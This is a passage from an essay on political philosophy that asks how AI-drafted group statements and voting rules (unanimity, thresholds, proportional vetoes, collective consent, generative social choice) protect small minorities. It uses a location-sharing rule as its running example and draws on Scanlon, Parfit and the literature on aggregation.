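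### Does the Habermas Machine meet Habermas's standard?

Several critics think that the Habermas Machine has little in common with the theory behind its name. Palomo Hernández argues in *Towards Automating Deliberation* (2025) that its designers misunderstood the role of agreement. Habermas holds that people who argue in good faith have to be open to reaching agreement, but that a discussion can succeed without it, and in a 2022 article he called consensus "unattainable". The machine, however, is designed to produce statements that people will endorse. Participants write and vote in private and never question or answer one another.

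Palomo Hernández also says that the system fails to meet two of Habermas's requirements. One is reflexivity, which lets participants challenge anything, including the agenda and the procedure. But in the experiments, a language model generated the questions, and the researchers removed those they thought might provoke offensive comments. The other is fallibility, which keeps every result open to further challenge, but the machine's process ends with a winning statement.

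Some of these criticisms concern how the researchers used the system and don't apply to every use. Participants could instead choose their own questions, as Palomo Hernández acknowledges. The system also doesn't require agreement, since it returns a winning statement even if everyone rates it badly. The statements remain open to challenge, because Tessler and colleagues intend them for further discussion.

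The lack of direct argument is harder to answer. Participants respond to one another indirectly, because the revised statement draws on everyone's critiques. But a woman who criticises rule A can't find out why others support it, and they can't ask her how likely the danger is. Habermas thinks people must be able to demand reasons from one another, and a summary of their views can't replace that, even if they like it.

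In *Computation and Deliberation*, a Communications of the ACM blog post, the technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra accepts that the experimental findings are statistically sound but denies that isolated people exchanging text with a machine are deliberating. He argues that disagreement and emotion help people understand the values behind each other's opinions, and that the researchers should have measured whether participants came to respect, trust or understand one another better. People may also examine a statement less critically if they think the machine is neutral.

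These effects are worth measuring in future experiments. But meeting in person also has drawbacks. A woman in hiding may be willing to describe her situation in a private text box but not in front of strangers, one of whom might know her relative. A system could offer a private channel for sensitive objections, and then a live discussion of the reasons once identifying details have been removed.

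Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, suspect that machine-drafted statements win approval partly because they may be vague enough to hide disagreement, and partly because the participants are calm, cooperative and mostly unaffected by the outcome. They worry that in real politics, where people have competing interests and unequal power, a popular draft may lose support once people see what they would have to give up.

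The evidence on vagueness is mixed, since Dong and colleagues found that ambiguous statements did not reliably win more support. The wartime dialogue between Israelis and Palestinians also shows that people can agree on specific demands when the stakes are high, although those participants already worked for peace. The point about unaffected participants is stronger. They differ from Rawls's impartial parties, who know that everything is at stake for the citizens they represent and so have to take the worst positions seriously. Someone who is sure a rule will never affect them has no such incentive.

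Lazar and Manuali also ask what reason the losing side has to accept a result that an AI system helped produce. With an ordinary vote, anyone can check how the ballots led to the outcome. A language model's drafts are much harder to explain or reproduce, and someone might secretly influence the model. In their view, people need to change their minds by engaging directly with those who disagree, because this helps them accept compromises and form a common will.

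Keeping the model out of the final vote, as Konya and colleagues did, answers part of this. People who lose the vote can then check the count, though they still can't check why the model offered these drafts and not others. Letting participants add their own drafts would be a further safeguard.

Lazar and Manuali think that language models could help people find information, understand one another's views and discuss policy informally, as long as the models don't settle disputes. For binding decisions they prefer procedures such as a majority vote, with constitutional limits that protect basic rights and persistent minorities. Rule A would win a majority vote between the two location rules, so the three people in hiding would have to rely on those limits.

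## Unanimity, thresholds and minority vetoes

One way to protect the three people in hiding from a majority vote is to require more agreement, up to unanimity. A unanimity rule looks like Scanlon's test turned into a procedure, because under both, one person can block a principle that everyone else likes. But they differ in which objections count and in what happens when somebody objects.

### What a unanimity rule protects

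Under a unanimity rule, people can refuse a proposal without giving a reason. In the parliament of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth, any deputy could end a session and cancel its decisions, and foreign powers bribed deputies to do so. In the location-sharing case, neither rule would pass, because eight people disapprove of rule A and twelve disapprove of rule B. A man who resents picking a contact could block a rule as easily as a woman whose life is at risk.

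A failed vote leaves the current arrangement in place. If the assistant currently shares nothing, someone who collapses at home will still get no help, although B would provide it with little burden on anyone. The outcome is worse if the assistant already follows A. When the group votes on replacing A with B, one of the seven people who mind the extra step vetoes the change, and people in hiding remain in danger.

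Scanlon's test compares A, B and "never share" on equal terms, whichever is in force, so the current arrangement has no such advantage. People have reason to want rules they can rely on, so the disruption of a change counts as a burden, but learning to pick a contact is a small burden.

Unanimous approval is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for passing Scanlon's test. Rule B passes with twelve people against it. If the panel had consisted only of the 92 people who approve of rule A, rule A would have had unanimous approval and still failed.

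### The costs of demanding more agreement

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock gave the best-known analysis of how much agreement to require in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They imagine someone choosing a voting rule before she knows which proposals will come up. Suppose a decision needs the consent of k people out of n. She expects two kinds of cost:

- **External costs, E(k),** are what she loses when other people make decisions that go against her. They are highest when any one person can act for the whole group. They fall as k rises and reach zero at k = n, because she can then block anything that would harm her.
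- **Decision costs, D(k),** are the time and effort of getting k people to agree. They rise with k, and steeply near n, because the last few people know that nothing can happen without them and can hold out for a better deal.

The best rule minimizes the total, E(k) + D(k), and one half has no special status in this sum. The best k is large when a decision could seriously harm someone, because E(k) is then high, and small when little is at stake, because a small k saves everyone time. A rule about who learns where people live should therefore need more agreement than a decision about the colour of an app's icon.

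Language models may shift this balance. If a model can redraft a text in minutes and predict how each person will react, D(k) falls for most values of k. Easier agreement is a reason to require more people to agree. But a better draft won't satisfy someone who is holding out for a reward.

The political scientist Douglas Rae later emphasized a weakness in this analysis. External costs reach zero under unanimity only if blocking a proposal never hurts anyone. The person lying injured at home is harmed by the group's failure to make a decision, and this harm increases with k.

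In the location-sharing case, a threshold rule has the further problem that it cannot accept B and reject A, because A has the higher approval rate. Both rules pass at any threshold up to 88%, only A passes from 89% to 92%, and neither passes above that.

### Why a bare majority might be fair

In 1969 Rae asked which threshold would most often give a person the result she voted for, and Michael Taylor proved in the same year that it is a simple majority. Under majority rule the larger side wins each vote, so no other rule could satisfy more people, either in a single vote or in total over many votes. If each person has the same chance as everyone else of being on each side, majority rule also gives each person the best odds of getting the result she voted for.

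The philosopher Brian Barry's *Political Argument* (1965) describes five people in a railway compartment with no sign to tell them whether they may smoke. Suppose each of them is equally likely to be for or against smoking, independently of the others. Under majority rule, a passenger gets her way if at least two of the other four agree with her, and the probability of that is 11/16, or about 69%. If smoking requires unanimous consent, she always gets her way when she is against it, but when she is for it she needs all four of the others to agree. Her overall chance is 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/16, or about 53%.

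The calculation treats every disappointment as equally bad. If one of the five has asthma, she loses far more when the others smoke than a smoker loses by waiting for the next station. The calculation also assumes that nobody belongs to a permanent minority. Neither assumption holds for people in hiding, who have much more at stake than most users and would probably keep losing votes in which others traded privacy for convenience. The Rae–Taylor result is a good argument for majority rule over a long run of ordinary decisions, but it doesn't justify rule A.

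In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron defends majority rule on other grounds, namely that it gives every person's judgement the same weight. People disagree in good faith about justice and rights, including about which objections are reasonable. The five people who dislike any sharing of their location may think that B violates their rights, and others may think that objection is unreasonable. If a company, a philosopher or a language model settles the disagreement, that judgement counts for more than anyone else's.

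Requiring more than a simple majority to make a change gives votes against it more weight than votes for it. If a change needs two-thirds of the votes, each vote against it cancels two votes for it. The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, with two options, majority rule is the only rule that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and lets a single change of mind break a tie.

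This is a strong argument about who should have the final say when people can't agree. It is a weaker argument for relying on an approval rate, because Waldron is writing about people's considered views of what is just. The 92 who approve of rule A told the researchers only how much they agreed with it, and most of them may never have thought about people in hiding. A vote on whether anyone could reasonably reject A would be closer to what Waldron defends, and the result might be very different. Even then, a woman in hiding who lost the vote might still be right, because the vote would show only that most people disagreed with her.

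### When no principle may pass

Everything so far assumes that some principle would pass Scanlon's test. The philosopher Thomas Nagel doubts this in *Equality and Partiality* (1991). His ideal of legitimacy also requires a kind of unanimity, in which everyone living under a political system should be able to accept its principles and institutions, though they need not accept every decision it produces. He thinks great inequality may make this ideal unattainable.

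Nagel's main example is aid from the rich to the poor. We can each look at the world impartially, but we also have our own lives, and what others can reasonably ask of us depends partly on how things look from within them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, any principle of aid will either seem to the rich to demand too much or seem to the destitute to do too little. Nagel argues that the poor could also reasonably reject a compromise that guaranteed everyone only basic goods, such as personal rights, security and the means to meet material needs, without asking the rich for great sacrifices.

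In the notation of the first section, c(P) is the strongest complaint against principle P. If all complaints fall on a single scale, some principle on any finite list must have the weakest c(P), and that principle passes unless there is a tie. Nagel departs from Scanlon in worrying that there may be no such scale, because the strength of a complaint depends partly on the standpoint from which someone weighs it.

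Defenders of Scanlon can answer that a reasonable person withdraws an objection once she sees that someone else would bear a much heavier burden. The rich may then have to accept very demanding principles. Some contractualists accept this consequence, while others argue that people can reject a principle that leaves them no room for their own projects.

Nagel's worry doesn't affect the present choice between A and B, because having to pick a contact is a far smaller burden than being found by a violent relative. But suppose chosen contacts almost never answered and only relatives did. Some people would then be in mortal danger under A, and others would die on the kitchen floor under B. If a single rule had to cover everyone, perhaps neither group could reasonably be expected to give way. High approval for one rule would show only which group was larger or had more sympathisers.

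Nagel still thinks people can bring agreement closer by changing their claims and motives, within reason. The company could also look for a better option, such as letting each user choose between relatives and a contact.

### Vetoes in proportion to size

If every group can block whatever it dislikes, there may be nothing left to choose. In the early 1980s, the economist Hervé Moulin addressed a formal version of this problem by limiting how many options each group could veto according to its size.

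Suppose two people have nine drafts to choose from. Each can block the four they like least, so at least one draft remains even if their lists don't overlap. Together, they can also block a draft if they both prefer the same alternative. In general, a group with a share s of the participants can block a draft if all its members prefer more than 1 − s of the available drafts to it. For a group of 30%, this means more than 70% of the drafts. The drafts that no group can block form the proportional veto core. According to *Computing the proportional veto core* (2020), Moulin showed that this way of distributing vetoes always leaves at least one option, and that no other rule with this guarantee leaves a smaller set.

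*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) proposes using such vetoes in systems like the Habermas Machine, which chooses its winner by the Schulze method. That method can override a minority to satisfy a slight majority. Tessler and colleagues found that minorities influenced the winning statements on average across their experiments, but this does not guarantee influence for any particular group.

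Chooi and colleagues illustrate the difference between the Schulze method and proportional vetoes with a model that writes 100 drafts, of which 99 are neutral and one insults a minority. If participants regard the neutral drafts as interchangeable, the Schulze method picks the insulting draft if even a slight majority prefers it. With proportional vetoes, the minority can block that draft if it makes up more than 1% of participants, because its members prefer the other 99% of the drafts.

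In their procedure, a model writes many drafts, and randomly chosen participants take turns removing the draft they like least until one remains. Chooi and colleagues tested a closely related procedure on simulated participants, with GPT-5 mini playing 100 different people who ranked 100 statements. Each method had access to only 20 of the people and 20 of the statements. The researchers measured how far the veto power of all 100 people would have to shrink before no group could block the chosen statement. A score of zero means that no group could block it even with full veto power.

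On abortion, the veto procedure averaged 0.0008, the Schulze method 0.011, and a random choice 0.061. Picking the statement with the most first-choice votes did worse than chance, at 0.087. GPT also did well at writing a new statement from the 20 it was given (0.0055), but when the researchers replaced the mixed population with conservatives only, its average rose to 0.23, worse than a random choice. The model may have been writing statements that would be common ground in the general population. Other models simulated the participants, so these results compare the methods on one set of simulated preferences, and real people might react differently.

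The mathematical guarantee also does little for very small groups. Chooi and colleagues prove that a sample of participants and drafts is enough to find a statement that no group can block, up to a margin of error ε. The required sample size depends on ε, not on the size of the population. But the guarantee doesn't protect groups whose share is smaller than ε, so covering three people in a hundred requires an ε below 0.03. With ε at 0.02 and 95% confidence, their formula gives about 340,000 drafts. The simulations suggest that far fewer may be enough in practice, but the three people would then have no guarantee of protection in advance.

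### Collective consent

A company might not need to find a single best rule. It could first ask which rules are acceptable at all and choose among those later. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, study this question under the name "collective consent". Each person ranks the options and also marks which ones he or she approves. The result is a set of options that may include all of them or none. They compare several ways of drawing the line:

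- A **threshold rule** accepts an option if at least a fixed share of people approve it.
- The **disapproval veto core** adapts Moulin's idea. A group of s people out of n can block an option if all of them disapprove of it and all of them prefer more than 1 − s/n of the options to it.
- The **approval-weighted veto core** replaces n with a, the number of people who approve the option. The group must prefer more than 1 − s/a of the options, so an option with fewer supporters is easier to block.

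Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues prove that threshold rules are the only ones that judge each option independently of the others and also meet three modest conditions, such as treating all voters alike. This independence makes a threshold easy to explain, but Scanlon's test can't judge options independently, because whether a complaint against one succeeds depends on the alternatives. The two veto cores are closer to the test in this respect, because they compare options with one another.

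The approval-weighted version also guarantees that every accepted option has the approval of at least half the people. If fewer than half approve, disapprovers outnumber approvers, so s/a is greater than 1 and the disapprovers can block the option however they rank the others. Small groups gain little from the change. Ten people out of a hundred can be sure of blocking about 11% of the options instead of 10%, while forty can block about 67% instead of 40%.

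None of the three rules blocks rule A:

| Rule | What it would take to block A | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Majority threshold | Fewer than 50 people approve A | 92 approve |
| Disapproval veto core | The three prefer more than 97% of the options to A | They prefer 50% |
| Approval-weighted veto core | The three prefer more than 96.7% of the options to A (1 − 3/92) | They prefer 50% |

With two options, B is the only alternative the three people can prefer to A. The other five who disapprove of A can't help block it, because they don't prefer B. Under the disapproval veto core, blocking A would take 51 people who disapproved of it and preferred B. Under the approval-weighted version, it would take 34 such people if everyone else approved of A. B also survives, so the company could still adopt either rule.

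The result changes if there are more drafts. Suppose a model writes dozens of rules and the three people prefer all the others to A. They can block A under the approval-weighted version once there are 31 drafts, and under the disapproval veto core once there are 34. The danger to people in hiding is the same with two drafts as with 34. With 101 drafts, any one of the hundred people could block their least favourite if they disapprove of it, so a man irritated by the extra step in rule B could block that rule.

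Whoever generates the drafts can strengthen or weaken a minority's veto by adding drafts that its members like or dislike. The veto rules also require people's views on nearly all the drafts. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) notes that participants on platforms such as Polis and Remesh evaluate only a small fraction of the statements, so software would have to estimate most of the rankings that a veto depends on.

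Moulin's original rule can also produce a strange result when there are many drafts. For example, there might be a hundred people and 101 drafts, where each person hates a different draft and everyone disapproves of the remaining one slightly less. Each person blocks the draft he or she hates. This removes a hundred drafts, each approved by 99 people, and leaves the one that nobody approves. The approval-weighted version accepts nothing, which at least reflects the fact that no draft has everyone's approval. This resembles Nagel's conclusion about aid.

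### What the CoVal and kidney data add

To see how often the rules disagree, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues applied them to five datasets. In CoVal, a dataset from OpenAI, people ranked four AI-generated responses to an ethical prompt and could flag any response as unacceptable. If a person didn't flag a response, the researchers counted it as approved by that person. The kidney data came from a survey in which 301 people reported how much weight they gave to eight features of patients waiting for a transplant. For each of 60 trials, the researchers invented 100 patients and used these weights to calculate which ones each person would approve.

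| | CoVal (319 prompts) | Kidney (60 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority threshold accepted an option that a group could block under the disapproval veto core | 50 | 37 |
| Disapproval veto core accepted an option that fewer than half approved | 52 | 60 |
| Approval-weighted veto core did either | 0 | 0 |

The first two rows are the most informative, because the zeros follow from the definitions. In about one CoVal prompt in six, a majority accepted a response that every member of a sizeable group flagged and ranked low. This is some evidence that high approval often coexists with concentrated opposition. The disapproval veto core had the opposite fault of accepting options with little support. In the typical kidney trial, only 8% of people approved of the least popular patient it accepted.

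With four responses to choose from, a group can block its least favourite only if it makes up more than a quarter of the participants. The CoVal figures therefore can't show how often a majority overrides 3% of people. The researchers also left out prompts where nobody flagged anything, so disagreement looks more common than it was. In the kidney trials, nobody approved or rejected the invented patients.

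In the kidney trials, a veto also differed from a complaint in Scanlon's sense. The people who could block a patient had nothing to lose if that patient received a kidney. The person with a complaint would be the patient, who had no vote. A minority veto protects people who share an opinion, whether or not they would bear the burden.

The third principle that Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues propose would even count against people in hiding. It compares options in pairs and removes an option when a decisively better one is available. A person counts in favour of A over B if they approve only A, or disapprove of both but prefer A. Seven people count in favour of A and three in favour of B, while the five who rate both 3 count for neither. This removes B and leaves A as the only acceptable rule.

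All these vetoes get stronger as more people share an objection. If thirty people were in hiding instead of three, their veto would be ten times as strong under the disapproval veto core. Under Scanlon's theory, one person in hiding can reject A as easily as thirty could, though this leaves open whether many small complaints can ever outweigh a large one. The advantage of a formal veto is that anyone can check the result, because applying it requires no judgement about whose reasons are good.

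### A statement for every large enough group

Another way to protect a minority is to write several statements instead of one meant to suit everyone. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to write a short list of statements, which may contradict one another, so that each large enough group has one that expresses its view.

Balanced justified representation is a criterion for a list of k statements shared among n people. Each person is matched with one statement, and each statement gets about n/k people. The list fails if there is a possible statement and a rating level such that at least n/k people all rate that statement at or above the level and their own matched statements below it. With 100 people and five statements, such a group needs at least 20 members.

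To build the list, the system looks for the statement that some group of n/k people would rate most highly, counting only the lowest rating in the group. It adds the statement, sets those people aside, and repeats with everyone else. Fish and colleagues prove that this meets the criterion if the model predicts ratings perfectly and always finds the best statement. Because real models do neither, Fish and colleagues also tested the method on people.

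In an August 2024 pilot, researchers asked 100 Americans about abortion policy and generated five statements from their answers. Three were clearly in favour of abortion rights and one was clearly against. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but supported keeping it legal in cases of special hardship. A new sample of 100 people then rated how well each statement captured their view, and the researchers matched 20 of them to each statement. Of the 100, 84 said their own statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one rated it below "well". When GPT-4o simply wrote five statements from the same answers, the figures were 78 and three.

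These results describe a divided public very well, but they don't measure agreement, because a person could feel perfectly represented by one statement and be appalled by another. The researchers chose the matches to make the ratings as high as possible. Across all ten statements in the survey, the average rating was 2.74 on a scale from 0 to 6, between "moderately" and "well".

Fish and colleagues also looked for groups with a claim to a different statement. The largest they found had five members, who all thought a statement calling for a ban on abortion in every case captured their view "exceptionally" and rated their own statement lower. That is well short of the 20 needed, so the list probably met the criterion. The three people in hiding would also fall short, because they could claim a statement of their own only if the list had at least 34.

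The follow-up paper *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) limits the total number of words instead of the number of statements. Each group controls a share of the words proportional to its size. If nine people hold one opinion and one person holds the opposite, the nine get 90% of the text. A list that gave both opinions equal space would mislead readers about how common each one is.

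Boehmer and colleagues tested this on drug reviews and on 41 people's suggestions for improving the city of Bowling Green, Kentucky. When they checked the Bowling Green list against a sample of other possible statements, they found a group with a claim to something better for 5% of those statements. The figure was between 13% and 37% for the four simpler methods they tried. However, GPT-4o predicted the ratings of these lists, with no participants rating them, and its predictions correlated only weakly with those of the GPT-4o component that had helped build the lists.

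A word limit helps very small groups more than a fixed number of statements does. In a 500-word report on the two location rules, three people out of a hundred would control 15 words, enough to say "Rule A could lead a violent relative to the door of someone in hiding." The company could still adopt rule A after printing that sentence.

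## Reasonable objections held by few people

Proportional vetoes give little protection to three people in a hundred, because a group's veto power grows with its size. Whether this is a fault depends on whether many small complaints can ever outweigh one grave complaint. Philosophers who accept most of Scanlon's theory disagree about this, and the answer determines how much a large majority for rule A could matter.

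### The worker in the transmitter room

In 1998 Scanlon defended the individualist restriction, his ban on adding different people's complaints together, with the case of Jones, who has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station. In Steuwer's (2021) version, in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, Jones is lying on the floor, suffering extremely painful electric shocks. The only way to save him is to interrupt the signal for about fifteen minutes, which would upset millions of people watching a World Cup match.

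If we add up the viewers' annoyance, a large enough audience will outweigh Jones's pain, and we ought to leave him there until the match ends. Scanlon thinks this is plainly wrong, however many people are watching. The restriction to individual complaints explains why, since no viewer has a complaint nearly as strong as Jones's and no one suffers the combined annoyance.

Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, quotes C. S. Lewis making the same point. If you and I each have a toothache of intensity x, we can say that the room contains 2x of pain, but "no one is suffering 2x". Rawls called the underlying idea the separateness of persons. A visit to the dentist can be worth the pain because the person who suffers it later benefits, but Jones gets nothing from other people's enjoyment of a football match.

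The restriction also fits Scanlon's aim of justifying principles to each person. One could tell a viewer that Jones would have suffered far more than she did, but one could not give Jones a similar answer, because no viewer's loss compares with his.

### One swimmer against five

The restriction is much less attractive when everyone faces the same loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes six swimmers trapped by the tide, five on one rock and one on another. A lifeguard has time to reach only one rock, and most people think she should save the five. But each of the five has the same complaint as the sixth, that the lifeguard would leave them to die. Under the restriction, none of them can add that four others would die too, because those deaths don't happen to them.

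Tossing a coin then looks like the only procedure that no one could reasonably reject. It gives every swimmer a 50% chance, and any other procedure gives someone a lower one. John Taurek, whose 1977 article started much of this debate, thought a rescuer may save either group and said he would toss a coin himself.

Scanlon wanted to show, without adding the five swimmers' claims together, that the lifeguard must save them. If there is one swimmer on each rock, their claims balance and the lifeguard may go to either. If a second swimmer is then added to the first rock and the lifeguard may still choose either, she is deciding as if that swimmer were not there. The second swimmer could reasonably reject a principle that gives her life no weight, so her claim has to break the tie.

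Otsuka (2000), in *Scanlon and the claims of the many versus the one*, objects that this argument adds claims together after all. The second swimmer's claim, compared on its own with the claim of the swimmer on the other rock, only produces another tie. It breaks the tie only when combined with the first swimmer's claim. Brooks (2002), in *Saving the Greatest Number*, agrees with Otsuka about this case, but also reports the philosopher Rahul Kumar's reply that the first swimmer makes no combined claim and is simply lucky to be with someone else. That reply describes her situation but doesn't explain why her luck should oblige the lifeguard to come to her rock.

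Some philosophers also doubt Scanlon's premise that a coin toss ignores the extra swimmer. Doggett (2009), in *What Is Wrong With Kamm and Scanlon's Arguments Against Taurek*, points out that if the lifeguard goes to that rock, she must rescue everyone on it, so the extra swimmer does affect what she has to do. Muñoz (2024), in *Each Counts for One*, distinguishes treating people equally, which means that it makes no difference who has which claim, from the further assumption that one more claim must break a tie. Scanlon's argument treats these as one idea. But a voting rule that requires a two-thirds majority, for example, treats all voters equally even though one extra vote often changes nothing.

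A lottery weighted by group size would give the five a 5/6 chance of rescue and the sixth swimmer a 1/6 chance, so every swimmer would affect the odds. Scanlon replies that the lifeguard has already taken the sixth swimmer's life fully into account, so she has no reason to hold a lottery.

The philosopher Frances Kamm, who developed the tie-breaking argument alongside Scanlon, has another argument that avoids combining claims. It is as bad if A alone dies as if B alone dies. It is worse if B and C both die than if B alone dies. So it is worse if B and C die than if A alone dies. Muñoz objects that this assumes that equally valuable lives are interchangeable, which someone like Taurek can deny.

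The claim that the lifeguard should save the five is more believable than any of these arguments for it. But even if counting people is a fair way to break ties, this doesn't help rule A, because the burdens of A and B are far from equal. Tie-breaking would matter if rule B also put someone in grave danger, for example because one user's chosen contact turned out to be violent. B would then endanger one person and A would endanger three, so we should choose B.

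### Forty years for one person, or five for each of many

Parfit argued that Scanlon should give up the restriction altogether. In what he calls Case Six, a woman named Blue and some number of other people will all die at 30 unless doctors treat them. There are two possible treatments:

| | Blue lives to | Each of the others lives to |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 30 | 30 |
| Treat Blue alone | 70 | 30 |
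| Treat everyone | 35 | 35 |

Blue would gain 40 years from the first treatment, and nobody would gain more than five from the second. Under the individualist restriction, the doctors should therefore treat Blue alone, even if there are a million others. Parfit calls this "clearly false". He thinks treating everyone would be better even if there were only six or seven others. With seven, the two treatments add the same total number of years (8 × 5 = 40), so the reason to prefer the second is that it spreads them more evenly.

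In a companion case, a man named Jack will die at 30 unless the doctors give him 40 more years, while the others will live to 70 anyway and could reach 75. Parfit finds it fairly plausible that the doctors should treat Jack, even if this means denying five years to each of twenty other people. The possible gains are the same as in Blue's case, but Jack, unlike Blue, would otherwise be much worse off than everyone else.

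Parfit concludes that Scanlon misdiagnosed utilitarians' mistake. Parfit thinks they are right to count how many people benefit, but should also consider how benefits and burdens are distributed. He would let each of the others in Case Six object on behalf of the group, and he would give people stronger grounds for rejecting a principle the worse off they are. The second change could protect someone like Jones without a ban on adding up different people's benefits and burdens.

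Defenders of the restriction can accept the verdict on Blue, or say that a theory without the restriction is no longer Scanlon's. The verdict is hard to believe when a million people would die at 30. The second reply may be correct, but it doesn't show that the restriction is true. Case Six is a strong argument against an absolute ban on adding complaints, but a weaker one for adding complaints of every size, because five years of life is a serious loss to each person. Parfit stresses that the benefits come "in significant amounts".

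### Adding only complaints of similar strength

Another of Parfit's examples compares one person who suffers agony for a hundred years with a million people who each suffer it for a hundred years less a day. It seems perverse to protect the one person instead of the million because of that extra day. But it seems just as wrong to leave Jones in pain for the sake of a football match. Limited aggregation is meant to respect both judgements by adding complaints together only if they are close enough in strength to the most serious one.

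Tomlin's *On Limited Aggregation* (2017) quotes Scanlon's 1998 suggestion that numbers matter when a lesser harm is still serious enough to be "relevant" to a greater one. Kamm defends a similar Principle of Irrelevant Utilities, which holds that some gains and losses are too small to consider when much more is at stake for someone else.

Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, sets out the most developed version. A person's claim is stronger the more she would gain from help and the worse off she would be without it. We compare each claim with the strongest competing claim and discard it if it is too weak by comparison. We then choose the option that satisfies the greatest total of the remaining claims, weighted by strength.

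To decide which claims are too weak, Voorhoeve imagines a person who favours her own interests as much as morality allows. She would be permitted to use her own resources to prevent herself from becoming paraplegic rather than to save a stranger's life. Paraplegia is therefore relevant to death, which means that preventing enough cases of it can outweigh saving a life. Mild headaches are irrelevant to death, because she would not be permitted to let a stranger die to avoid one, so preventing any number of them cannot outweigh saving a life.

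Many people share these judgements. Voorhoeve reports an online survey of 532 people, mainly philosophy students and members of a philosophers' mailing list. Of these, 63.9% thought that enough cases of paraplegia could outweigh a death but that no number of headaches could. Another 31.2% thought that neither could, and only 4.1% thought that both could. Voorhoeve acknowledges that the sample is unrepresentative. He also mentions the public outrage in 1990 when Oregon officials, ranking treatments by cost-effectiveness, recommended giving capping teeth priority over treating terminal appendicitis.

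One well-known difficulty is that an option nobody will choose can change the decision. Suppose that a thousand cases of paraplegia outweigh one death, that a billion severed fingers outweigh a thousand cases of paraplegia, and that a severed finger is irrelevant to a death. If we can prevent either the paraplegia or the severed fingers, but not both, we should save the fingers. If saving a dying person becomes a third option, the fingers become irrelevant and we should prevent the paraplegia, even though we still let that person die.

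Voorhoeve replies that ordinary morality sometimes works this way. You may keep your spare room empty even though an asylum seeker needs it. If a friend you promised the room to then asks for it, you can no longer keep it empty, but you may still give it to the asylum seeker. The promise rules out one option without requiring you to choose the friend. Similarly, saving other people's fingers instead of a dying person's life would be disrespectful to that person in a way that preventing paraplegia would not.

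Tomlin finds this kind of reply convincing but raises a harder problem for cases where people on the same side have claims of different strengths. Suppose a lifeboat crew can reach either a hundred people facing a mild impairment or ten facing a severe one, and the hundred claims together outweigh the ten. The crew should then save the hundred. But they learn that a dying person is with the hundred. If every claim has to be relevant to the strongest claim anywhere in the case, the mild impairments no longer count, because they are irrelevant to a death. The ten severe impairments together outweigh the dying person's claim, so the crew should now save the ten and leave behind the dying person and the hundred others.

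Comparing each claim only with the strongest claim on the other side avoids this result but produces another strange one. Suppose ten people facing severe impairment narrowly outweigh one dying person. Now add one person with a mild impairment to the dying person's side and a billion such people to the other side. The one person's claim counts because it is compared with a severe impairment, while the billion claims do not count because each is compared with a death. The single extra claim can therefore tip the decision towards the much smaller group.

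Mann defends and extends limited aggregation in *The relevance view*, responding to Tomlin. Joe Horton argues that every version faces a "fatal dilemma": either a losing group can become the winner even though the other side gained more and stronger claims, or combining two losing groups can produce a winner. Hart (2024), in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, denies that this is fatal. Given these difficulties, nobody should treat limited aggregation as a finished formula. But they are a poor reason to let headaches outweigh a death, because a judgement about two simple groups can be correct even if we don't know how to extend it to mixed ones.

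### Seven small burdens, or seven million

A fully aggregative view adds up all burdens, so for the original hundred people it gives the same sum as Harsanyi's argument. The objection of the seven who mind picking a contact is outweighed as long as d, the burden of being in danger under A, is more than about 2.3 times the burden on each of them.

If picking a contact takes five minutes, seven million people would lose about 67 years between them. Suppose each of the three people in hiding has a one-in-ten chance of being killed under A, and would otherwise live another fifty years. Their combined expected loss is 15 years (3 × 0.1 × 50). Measuring both burdens in time is crude and leaves out the fear of being found, but it shows how a loss of five minutes each for millions of people could outweigh a serious risk to three lives.

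| View | 7 burdens against 3 | 7 million against 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Add all burdens | A wins only if d is below about 2.3 | A wins if d is below about 2.3 million |
| Add all burdens, with extra weight for the worse off | A needs an even smaller d | A needs a smaller d than in the row above, but can still win |
| Limited aggregation | A loses | A loses |
| Individualist restriction | A loses | A loses |

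The second row follows Parfit's proposal only if trivial burdens add up as significant ones do, which his argument leaves open. Limited aggregation gives a clear answer because no one may leave a stranger in mortal danger to save five minutes. Tomlin's problem doesn't arise here, because both ways of testing relevance compare the extra step with the danger to people in hiding.

The comparison of seven million with three also assumes that people in hiding are extremely rare. If the original proportions held in a larger population, there would be three million people in hiding alongside the seven million who mind the extra step. More users in the same proportions would not strengthen the case for A, even for someone who adds everything up.

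Limited aggregation and the individualist restriction can give different results when B has more serious costs. Suppose chosen contacts respond more slowly than relatives, so that some people who fall at home never walk again. Each of them loses less than someone killed by a violent relative, so A still fails under the individualist restriction. Under limited aggregation, enough such injuries could outweigh the danger to the three. Limited aggregation might also help the five who dislike any sharing, if a lasting loss of privacy is serious enough to be weighed against the danger of lying injured without help. Enough people with their complaint could then justify rejecting B in favour of never sharing a location.

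### Complaints before and after the outcome

So far, the three have already been in hiding when they rate rule A. Suppose instead that the hundred people rate it years earlier, when none has any reason to fear a relative. All of them might approve it, and three might later have to hide. Whether those three then have a complaint against the rule depends on when we assess complaints.

In 1998 Scanlon assessed complaints *ex post*, in the light of how people's lives turn out. This would rule out almost every useful but risky practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of Bob, a pedestrian killed by a careful driver. Bob loses more by dying early than anyone else would lose if nobody could drive, so a principle that allows driving would fail. The alternative is to assess complaints *ex ante*, by each person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. Bob benefits from traffic throughout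 his life, and his chance of dying in an accident is very small, so he has no strong complaint beforehand. Scanlon and most other contractualists now assess complaints *ex ante* or combine the two approaches.

The best-known defence of the *ex ante* approach is by Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*. Rüger explains it through one of Frick's examples, in which a virus will kill a million children unless we produce one of three vaccines:

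- **Vaccine 1** saves every child but leaves each with one paralysed leg.
- **Vaccine 2** gives each child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying.
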